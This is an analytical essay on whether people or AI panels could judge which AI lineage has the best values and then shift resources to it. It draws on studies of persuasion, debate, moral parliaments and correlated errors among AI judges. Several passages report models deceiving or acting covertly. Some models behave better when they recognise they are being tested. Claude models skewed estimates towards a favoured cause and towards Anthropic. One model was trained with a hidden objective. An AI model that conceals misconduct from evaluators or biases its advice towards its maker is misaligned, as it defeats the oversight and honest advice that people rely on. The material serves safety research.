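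Most models gave estimates that favoured the good cause. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots, then revised its assumptions several times to reach 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the current figure as honest. Qwen models were more open about aiming for the good cause. In a more realistic task, Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards their own maker.

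Betley and colleagues note that the biases were often small and that they created all the tasks for the study. They measured distortion in factual answers and practical advice, and did not test whether a biased adviser changes anyone's moral views. These distortions still matter, because AI advice is supposed to remove factual errors from moral reflection. A careful judge could put the same question to advisers from several lineages and investigate wherever they disagreed. Diversity would then make the best lineage easier to recognise, unless all the lineages had the same bias, for example in favour of giving AI systems more power.

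### Candidates that argue their own case

Lineages would also have a reason to persuade their judges. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the attitude experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a nonpolitical topic.

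The strongest human group in the first experiment was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Among participants in the first two experiments who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

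None of this measures how well people judge a candidate's values, since the AIs argued for policies and a charity, not for themselves. But the results suggest that people are bad at noticing dishonesty in conversation, because participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. To know whether a lineage was honest, a judge would have to check its claims independently.

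In the earlier model of a judge, persuasive skill unrelated to value adds noise to the scores. If r was 0.5 and differences in persuasive skill doubled the variance of the scores, r would fall to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. It would fall further if the better lineages refused to use misleading arguments that worked. If all the lineages were equally persuasive, their skill would raise every score by the same amount and r would stay at 0.5.

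Judges could limit how much each candidate writes, because AI's advantage in the experiments seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than elite debaters who had received extra coaching. Judges could also wait several months before deciding, because the effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Waiting would help less if the candidates could keep talking to the judges.

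### Candidates that recognize a test

Judges who distrust arguments can watch what a lineage does, but a lineage that knows it is being watched may behave better than it otherwise would. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for instance by lying or secretly breaking rules. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

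Newer work suggests that models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing gives 0.5 and telling them apart perfectly gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

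Judges could not rely on a model's answers to show whether it had recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers, and found in each an internal signal that separated tests from ordinary conversation better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test questions contained no sign that the model had recognized a test.

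The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied with requests more often in one setting than in the other by over one percentage point. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. However, an outside evaluator declined to judge one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test awareness the blind spot of every method that relies on behaviour.

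A blind spot could hide most of a bad lineage's deception from testers. Suppose the lineage deceives people in 10% of ordinary conversations but behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, it will deceive the testers only 1% of the time. An honest lineage that makes an innocent mistake in 1% of conversations will have the same test record.

These experiments come closer to testing values than the persuasion studies do, because they check whether a model's good conduct depends on being observed. But they are about misconduct, so they can't show which of two honest lineages has the better idea of a good future.

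People do better when they can look inside a model. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The teams in this exercise were trying to identify an AI's aim, but other researchers had planted it, and nobody had to decide whether it was good.

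### Judging a more capable system

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In one such method, debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a false answer is harder to defend when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws in it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried this with 507 human judgments on little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges chose between a true statement and a false one. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

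| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Several judges, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved judges' accuracy, but a single adviser did not. The improvement is less impressive compared with the 50% judges would get by guessing. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was far from statistically significant, so it only weakly supports their claim that the benefit carries over to related questions.

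We can translate these figures into the earlier model, though only as an illustration. If a judge's scores have a correlation of r with true value, the judge will pick the better of two lineages with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π.

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time has an r of about 0.24, and one who is right 65.3% of the time has an r of about 0.46. With ten lineages and the power to move 40% of resources, the first judge would gain 0.15s and the second 0.28s. So if people could judge values as well as the voting groups judged science, their r would be close to the 0.5 used in the earlier examples.

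Other experiments have been less favourable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human judges. In one, the judges were shown opposing arguments, and in the other, an AI guided their research. Neither method gave an overall advantage over consulting a model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a review which found that people find it harder to add anything useful when the AI alone already outperforms them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes that assistance for humans overseeing superhuman systems has to make errors easier to detect, since people who repeat a model's mistakes provide no check on it.

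Experiments in which weaker AI models judge stronger ones give a clue about which errors are easiest to catch. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a more capable model propose solutions to programming and logic problems while another copy of it criticized them. The criticism helped the weaker judge in three of five pairings. In those three, the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often but rejected correct ones about as often as before. A critic can prove that a program is faulty with a single input that makes it fail, but cannot prove a program correct that way.

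All of these studies used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell that debate had helped. If two lineages debated what to do with distant galaxies and most of the audience changed its mind, an experimenter would not know whether the audience had learned something or been misled, because nobody has known correct answers to questions about values. Debate might still expose factual errors and contradictions in each side's case, but leave judges to rely on their own discernment when choosing between two consistent ideals.

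### Ruling out bad lineages

The evidence suggests that people are better at excluding bad lineages than at choosing the best one. They can learn more from a single serious deception than from a long clean record. Suppose that half of all lineages are bad, that a good lineage passes an inspection 99% of the time, and that a bad one passes 90% of the time because it usually recognizes the inspection. A pass lowers the probability that a lineage is bad only from 50% to 48%, but a failure raises it to 91%. Failures are still not conclusive. Li and colleagues note that a model may also misbehave in a simulation when it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

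Excluding the lineages that score lowest can help as much as favoring the one that scores highest. Suppose ten lineages have equal shares of resources and the judge has an r of 0.5. The expected gain is 0.23s if the judge excludes the three lowest-scoring lineages and divides their resources among the other seven. It is the same if the judge instead moves that amount, 30% of all resources, to the highest-scoring lineage. This judge would pick the truly best lineage only about 30% of the time, but would exclude it only about 8% of the time.

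Exclusion is also safer than backing the favourite when a few lineages can fool the judge. With a hundred lineages, excluding the bottom thirty gains 0.25s, while moving 30% of resources to the favourite gains 0.38s. If, as before, each lineage has a 1% chance of fooling the judge completely, the gain from backing the favourite drops to 0.14s, because the favourite has probably fooled the judge. The gain from exclusion hardly changes, since a lineage that fools the judge only keeps its own share.

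The method helps most if the worst lineages do great harm. In the earlier example of threats, the 1% of resources used to carry them out made the total value negative. If people excluded the lineages responsible for half of the threats and put those lineages' resources to good use, the total would rise to about 0.5. People would not have to rank the remaining lineages, and they can observe when a lineage carries out a threat.

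Excluding some lineages is worth much less if good ones are rare and the others are merely worthless. If one lineage in ten is good, excluding three of the others raises its share from 10% to 14%, and it would have to gain the rest through trade. Trade works best when there are few rivals, but rivals may be hard to exclude, because a lineage that wants to fill galaxies with copies of itself could be honest and considerate, without pretending, for as long as anyone could inspect it.

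## Whether AI institutions could tell which lineage is best

Human inspectors have limited time and attention. AI judges could read every record a lineage leaves, run millions of test conversations and follow moral arguments that are too long for a person. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that AI will become better at ethical reasoning than any human, people may want to let it do some of the judging.

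In the simplest arrangement, people choose one trusted model as the evaluator, give it each lineage's record and a list of standards, and accept its scores. Any flaw in that model affects every score. A panel collects scores from several models, perhaps one from each lineage, and averages them or takes a vote. Its rules could bar members from scoring their own lineage. A moral parliament gives seats to moral views instead of models.

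### How a moral parliament decides

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Nick Bostrom's idea for how one person could decide under moral uncertainty. The person lists the moral theories they find plausible and gives each a credence. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so a theory with 30% credence has 30 delegates out of 100. The delegates consider a set of options and can trade votes, propose new options or agree on a compromise before each votes for one option.

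Newberry and Ord's example is Kira, who is choosing dinner.

| Moral view | Delegates | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrates' welfare matters too | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| All animals' welfare matters | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20 | Linguine with clams, lentil curry |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most plausible, she orders the pork pie. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly object to it, while many strongly object to the pork pie.

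The delegates compromise because they believe a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Suppose 60 delegates want to give all influence to lineage A and 40 want to give it all to lineage B. Each side values its own choice at 10, the other side's at 0, and a division of influence between the two at 8. Under majority rule, the 60 would vote for A and get 10. In a lottery where everyone votes for their favourite, the larger side can expect only 6 and the smaller side 4, so both prefer the division.

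In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates expect a lottery weighted by votes, but the option with the most votes wins, so a fringe option can't win by luck. They admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice, so their method relies on the parliament being imaginary. AI delegates would be real, and they might have read about the method in their training data. Their parliament might have to actually hold the lottery, which would give a terrible lineage with 1% of the votes a 1% chance of winning.

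A parliament's majority votes can also be inconsistent. Suppose a third of the delegates rank three lineages A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the lineages compete two at a time, starting with A against B, C wins. If B and C compete first, A wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes could choose the winner. Newberry and Ord note that considering more decisions together reduces such problems, but that a single decision about everything would be too complex to be useful.

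### A parliament that acts only on broad agreement

Dale and Saad apply the idea to the danger that a capable AI might find an evolutionary debunking argument convincing and abandon the values its developers gave it. Such arguments hold that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, so we are not justified in holding them.

Dale and Saad therefore propose giving power to a parliament of AIs that differ in design, training data or instructions. The members can affect the world only through their votes, and the parliament acts only with a high level of agreement. If an argument misleads only some members, the parliament does nothing, and people can usually correct inaction later.

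One small proposed test uses three copies of GPT-4, tuned to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes in moral rules that hold whatever the consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality. The copies receive fabricated evidence that our belief that early death is bad is an evolutionary accident. They then vote on whether to kill a person, who is in fact fictional, in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the rules require consensus, one vote against the killing is enough to pass the test.

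This caution would be a drawback in a judge of lineages. A parliament that had to be unanimous would rarely move resources to any lineage, good or bad. If every lineage had a member, a bad lineage could veto its own exclusion. Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach loses much of its appeal where delay is dangerous, as in highway driving. Competition between lineages may be another such case, because the fastest-growing lineage gains influence while the parliament does nothing.

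### Who chooses the judge

A judge has values of its own. Suppose that each of ten lineages trains an evaluator on its own values, and each evaluator ranks its own lineage first. Choosing an evaluator then means choosing a lineage. People could appoint another judge to choose among the ten evaluators, but someone would have to choose that judge's standards too, which leads to a regress of judges.

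A parliament does not escape the regress, because credences determine the seats and a public institution would have to decide whose credences to use. Newberry and Ord can take the credences as given because they are describing one person's decision. Giving every lineage equal seats would not be neutral, because a company could gain seats by splitting one lineage into five near-copies. In Newberry and Ord's version, splitting a theory into variants also splits its credence, so it gains no seats. They concede that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

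Dale and Saad describe a similar problem. Someone who doubts all human values might try to align AI with the true moral theory, whatever that turns out to be. But choosing to aim at the true theory is itself a value judgement, so the same doubt applies to it.

A good reply to the regress is that we may be surer of a procedure than of any conclusion. Two people who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that a judge should listen to all sides, avoid contradicting itself and change its mind when it hears a better argument. They could appoint a judge for how it reasons before they agree on which lineage is best.

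They don't need to be sure that the procedure works. Suppose there are ten lineages, and our favourite has a 20% chance of being the best. If the procedure works, it finds the best lineage 40% of the time, and if it fails, it does no better than chance, at 10%. The procedure is a better bet than our favourite if it has more than a one-in-three chance of working. If failure means that it never finds the best lineage, it needs more than a 50% chance of working.

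But each part of the procedure leaves many questions undecided. Requiring consistency rules out confused value systems, but an AI that wants only paperclips can be perfectly consistent. Before a judge can listen to all sides, someone has to decide what the sides are, and whether anybody speaks for animals or digital minds.

Openness to argument is harder still, because lineages will differ on how much of it is right. Dale and Saad think AIs should err towards changing their values too little, because a mistaken change could make a safe system dangerous, whereas people may be able to correct an AI that changed too little. A follower of a morally cautious tradition would want a judge that was even less open.

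The reply makes the problem smaller, because people who could never agree on a complete set of values may agree on some standards of reasoning. But they would still be choosing standards that favour some lineages over others, and they would want evidence that a judge who meets those standards is more likely to be right.

### How well AI reasons about morality

Language models sometimes give inconsistent moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how chat models and a sample of Americans responded to the same moral dilemmas. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and most also leaned towards answering "no". "Should I report my friend?" and "Should I keep quiet?" can describe the same choice, so a model that leans towards "no" may change its advice when the wording changes. The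 models tested are about two years old, and newer ones may do better.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) graded how models reasoned in 1,000 scenarios, using more than 23,000 criteria, such as whether an answer identified an important consideration or weighed a trade-off. Models' results on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict their scores, so the most capable model might not be the best moral judge. The models were also partial to certain theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. In a parliament of such models, some theories might have better advocates than others, regardless of how many seats each theory held.

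People seem willing to accept moral advice from AI. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, participants rated GPT-4o's advice on dilemmas from a *New York Times* ethics column as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. These ratings show that the advice was convincing, but participants in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues were bad at noticing when an AI's claims were inaccurate.

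An AI parliament needs delegates that can represent an assigned theory. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed a parliament in which every delegate edits the others' answers before all of them score the results. They tested only the scoring. After seeing 40 examples, Claude, Bard and ChatGPT rated 20 new answers by how well each fitted deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The error was 57.3% lower than in a baseline where the models gave a single overall score. But the baseline models had seen no examples, so the examples may explain the improvement. The researchers could also compare the ratings with human scores, because people can say roughly what a utilitarian would conclude, but they have no such scores for whether utilitarianism is true.

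### Nine judges

A panel's main advantage is that its members' mistakes can cancel out, but this depends on the mistakes being independent.

Suppose that the true value of lineages has a variance of 1. Each judge's score is the true value plus an error with a variance of 3, so the score has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 1/√4, or 0.5, with the truth. Now nine such judges average their scores. If every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of ρ, the average error has a variance of

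3 × (1 + 8ρ)/9,

and the panel's correlation with the truth is

r = 1/√(1 + 3 × (1 + 8ρ)/9).

The panel's r is 0.87 if the judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only 0.54, hardly better than one judge's, if the errors are correlated at 0.8. Even an unlimited number of judges with correlated errors would leave r at 0.54. In the earlier model, with ten lineages and the power to move 40% of resources, the independent panel would raise the gain from 0.31s to 0.53s, and the correlated panel only to 0.33s.

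Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of judges. For n judges it is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with errors correlated at 0.8 are equivalent to 9/7.4, or about 1.2, independent judges.

### How independent current models are

Kohli (2026) ran almost exactly this experiment with real models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

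The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Human annotators' errors were more independent, equivalent to those of between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators across three datasets, although the annotators' majority vote had defined the correct answers.

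Better models do not seem to make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. On a general test set, each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.21 in a larger panel of weaker models. On safety questions, which come closer to testing values, the correlation was 0.60. The three models were right on 71% of these questions on average, and their majority vote was right on 68%.

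Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as strongly correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models, all made by Google. In earlier work, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

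The next table applies the measured correlations to the nine-judge example. This is only an illustration, because the studies counted right and wrong answers instead of measuring errors in a score.

| Source of the error correlation | ρ | r with nine judges | r with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ten judges built from weaker models | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
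| Kohli, nine judges | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Shared errors would also weaken Dale and Saad's parliament. Suppose a misleading argument persuades each of two members 10% of the time. It would persuade both 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but about 6% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

The best-known claim that models are alike is less secure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The similarity between different models' answers averaged 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means the same meaning. The researchers warned that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

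Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same request will always look somewhat similar. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72. Some excess similarity remained, and in their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. They concluded that the published evidence doesn't establish that the hivemind exists, but they didn't claim to refute it.

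Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different instructions reliably made the answers more varied. Hossain and colleagues found no sign on their main test set that different instructions made judges more independent. Judges with different styles of instruction had errors as strongly correlated as judges with the same style.

Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each example and also found that AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's preferences differed. This finding matters more for a judge of values, because people's preferences among value systems differ a great deal.

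Adding judges of a different kind is more promising. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, although a majority vote of the best three models alone was still slightly more accurate.

Humans could play the same role. Suppose a person joins the nine AI judges whose errors are correlated at 0.8, and that this person is no more accurate than they are but makes independent errors. Giving the person 45% of the weight raises r from 0.54 to 0.65, while giving them one vote in ten raises it only to 0.57. So a mixed panel should give its human members far more than an equal share of the weight, provided their errors are independent of the AIs' errors. They may not be, because the AIs learned from human writing.

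Greater variety among lineages might eventually make AI judges more independent, so the diversity hedge would improve the judges as well as the candidates. But averaging their judgments removes only the errors they don't share. If every developer trains its models to please customers, nine lineages could disagree about much else and still all prefer values that please customers.

### A taste for AI-written text

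AI judges may also favour text written by AI. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked models to choose between two products or two scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by an AI. In the version published in *PNAS* in 2025, five models chose the product with the GPT-4 description 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the published results and found no clear sign that each model prefers its own writing. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the other results predicted, with a margin of error that included zero. The study could have detected a preference of about 4 points, but not a much smaller one. All five models shared a preference for AI-written text, so a rule against judging one's own lineage would not have removed that shared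 preference.

The shared taste would do little harm if every candidate submitted AI-written text, but it would matter if a judge weighed a lineage's polished defence against complaints written by the people it had harmed. One remedy is to rewrite all submissions in the same style. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which this reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half.

A lineage could still gain an advantage from other kinds of similarity to the judge. *Great Models Think Alike* found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, Claude models gave answers that favoured Anthropic, which suggests that loyalty to a developer can have the same effect. In both cases the choice of judge partly determines which lineage wins, as the regress implies.

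### Problems with a known target

AI systems do much better when someone can tell them what counts as success. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) studied automated alignment researchers, AI agents that research how to make other AI systems safe, and gave them defined failures to fix. When a failure is defined in advance, people can check whether the agents fixed it, even if nobody understands how they did it. A contest between value systems has no predefined measure of success to check the result against.

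Diverse teams of AIs don't provide a way to tell which lineage is best either. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that groups of AIs that think differently will make deeper discoveries than a single superintelligent system. In one of its examples, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, but a few dissenters kept working on the idea that bacteria were responsible and eventually found decisive evidence. This supports keeping unpopular lineages in existence. But the dissenters could persuade their colleagues because evidence could settle the question, and nobody knows what decisive evidence for a value system would look like.

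Some questions about a lineage have verifiable answers. People could ask AI agents to find cases where a lineage broke a promise, concealed a fact or carried out a threat, and then check the evidence themselves. This would help exclude bad lineages even if the agents had poor moral judgement.

People could still set an artificial target for the surviving lineages, such as approval by a panel of AI judges. The lineages would then compete to meet it, and the winner might be the one that best exploited the judges' shared errors.

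## Whether a judge could give the best lineage influence

Even if a judge correctly identifies the best lineage, the gain in the earlier model depends on a, the share of resources the judge can move. With ten lineages, a perfect judge gains 0.62s if they can move 40% of resources and 0.03s if they can move 2%.

Most of those resources belong to lineages that the judge ranks lower. Those lineages have their own values, so they will usually see a transfer as a loss. The judge needs either the power to overrule them or a way to get their agreement.

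### The amplification dilemma

A body that can take resources from any lineage and give them to another can also give everything to one lineage and delete the rest. If it makes a mistake, or if somebody takes control of it, the world permanently loses its diversity. A body without the power to move resources can publish rankings, but the lineages near the bottom can ignore them.

Most international organizations are weak in this way. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from countries it believes are trying to build weapons. This gives the agency little influence over a country that doesn't need the help. Assadi adds that global bodies that could enforce their decisions directly would be a world government.

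A judge's power could fall between these extremes, because excluding bad lineages takes much less power than giving everything to a favourite. Suppose that ten lineages have one unit of resources each, the judge commands force worth four units, and the stronger side wins any conflict. If the other lineages stay neutral, the judge can exclude the three it ranks lowest. It can't take everything from nine lineages and give it to the tenth, because that would require more than nine units, and a judge with that much force could do almost anything it liked.

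But a judge of this strength could act more than once. After it excludes three lineages and divides their resources among the rest, the remaining seven hold about 1.4 units each, so it can overcome only two at a time. By repeating the process, it could still reduce ten lineages to two. Lineages that foresee this have a reason to defend the first targets, even if those targets deserve exclusion.

### Three conditions for choosing the future

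Assadi's paper is about what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers came to outnumber hunter-gatherers and displaced them, although early farmers were less healthy. Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid such a future without a world government, strong coordination between many parties, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. Any of these might preserve a good lineage, but they differ in how much they would help a judge give it more influence.

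A world government would be the most obvious way to carry out a verdict, because it could move resources and use its monopoly on legitimate force to ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but lead somewhere undesirable. However, its rulers might not care about the verdict. Assadi notes that a world government could arise through conquest if one country's growth suddenly accelerated. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and a similar acceleration today might take a country from 15% to 95%. The rulers of the resulting government would have gained power by winning a competition, and they would bring their own values.

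A world government could also become a tyranny that nobody can remove. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could safely stagnate because it would have no rivals to fall behind, and that avoiding all change would help it stay in power. If the world government instead dissolved, the favoured lineage would then have to defend what it had received. Even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time that life on Earth has left.

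Coordination without a central power has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved along one spot a day, and the fishers monitored one another. Countries have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In both cases everyone could expect to benefit, and in Alanya everyone had a turn at the best spots. Acting on a verdict about values would require some members to accept less influence forever. Members could therefore coordinate more easily to protect existing shares or ban threats than to give the winning lineage more influence, unless they had agreed to a transfer before they knew who would lose.

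If defence has a strong advantage over attack, each lineage can ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi mentions that the expansion of the universe will eventually isolate groups of galaxies in a similar way. Strong defences would protect good and bad lineages equally, without any judge. A judge could not move resources by force, and the outcome would depend on how much each lineage held when it became secure.

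Assadi shows how to turn the three conditions into a minimum probability of an unchosen future. With invented numbers, suppose the chance of a world government is 30%, the chance of strong coordination without one is 40%, and the chance of a strong defensive advantage without either is 50%. The chance that all three are missing is then

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%.

A further 21% of futures have only the defensive advantage, so good lineages may survive but no judge can force others to give way. In the remaining 58%, a judge could have the means to amplify the best lineage. Someone relying on the diversity hedge should therefore be less optimistic than someone who only wants to avoid an evolutionary future, because a defensive advantage is enough to avoid that future but doesn't give a judge any power over other lineages.

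### The lock-in paradox and Hanson's reply

MacAskill's lock-in paradox applies to a judge of lineages, because people would have to lock in this institution to keep values open to change. The judge would have to last long enough to learn something, and have the authority to stop any lineage from taking over in the meantime. MacAskill suggests, for example, international rules to keep any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law keeps one company from dominating a market.

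In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that such rules are the more likely route to lock-in. He says values might stop changing because a single power with stable values takes over the world, or because long competition leaves only the fittest values. He accepts that competition might eventually make values converge, but guesses that they would converge a lot faster under central bodies that could regulate competition. He complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk of his own remedy.

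Hanson's comparison may not apply to AI lineages, because it depends on competition being slow. Human cultures take generations to displace one another, whereas AI systems can copy themselves and change within months. If competition could determine which lineage prevails in a few years, a central body would have less opportunity to make things worse. Hanson also doubts that immortality makes values stable, since firms, cities and nations outlive their members and their values still change. If he is right, a takeover by either a lineage or one of his central bodies is less likely to fix one set of values forever. But whichever took over would still have a monopoly even if its values drifted, and the lineages it had deleted would not return.

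One response is to give the judge very limited powers. Suppose it may take no more than 5% of a low-ranked lineage's remaining resources each decade. After a century it could have moved about 40%, the same share as in the earlier examples. If people discover after twenty years that it has backed the wrong lineage, it will have moved at most about 10%. A slow judge makes it easier to change course, but it also lets bad lineages keep their resources for longer. Someone would still have to enforce the limit, and whoever did so would need oversight too.

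### Allocating new resources centrally

A central authority could avoid confiscating anything from existing lineages by allocating only new resources, such as additional computer chips, electricity or the right to settle a region of space. If it controlled all the growth, it would decide how half of all resources were used after the total had doubled once, and seven eighths after three doublings.

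This works only if the authority controls every source of growth. A lineage that builds its own chip factories or reaches unclaimed resources first can grow without an allocation.

The authority could also lose control by giving one lineage too much. If ten equal lineages double their total resources and the favourite receives all the growth, it ends up with 55% of the total. It is then stronger than all the others combined, and possibly stronger than the authority, which might be unable to enforce a later verdict against it. A cautious authority would therefore stop well before that point or divide the growth among several good candidates.

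### Accepting a verdict in advance

Lineages might agree to accept a judge's ranking before they know the result. Suppose ten lineages with equal shares of resources consider a contract that gives everything to whichever one a judge later ranks highest. A lineage that values resources linearly and thinks it has a 10% chance of winning expects the same amount whether or not it signs. If it thinks it has a 30% chance, it expects signing to triple its resources. Many lineages will believe that their own values are best, so all ten might sign, most of them out of overconfidence.

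Lineages with diminishing returns would usually refuse an advance agreement. With square-root returns, for example, a guaranteed tenth of everything is worth about three times as much as a one-in-ten chance of all of it. Advance agreements might therefore be most useful among rivals, where moral trade achieves least. But a lineage that wants only paperclips and knows that the judge cares about people would never sign one.

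The contract also has to hold after the verdict. Assadi discusses two countries that agree one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by dividing the disputed resources accordingly, but the weaker country couldn't be sure that the stronger one wouldn't use its gains to demand more. A losing lineage has the same reason for distrust, and it may want to back out of the contract as soon as evidence suggests it will lose.

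One remedy is escrow, in which parties hand over money in advance and lose it if they break the agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for environmental treaties, and Assadi suggests extending it to other agreements. If each lineage deposits 40% of its resources, the escrow holder can give the deposits to the winner without taking anything by force. But deposited resources may earn less while everyone waits, so lineages that stay outside the scheme could outgrow those that join.

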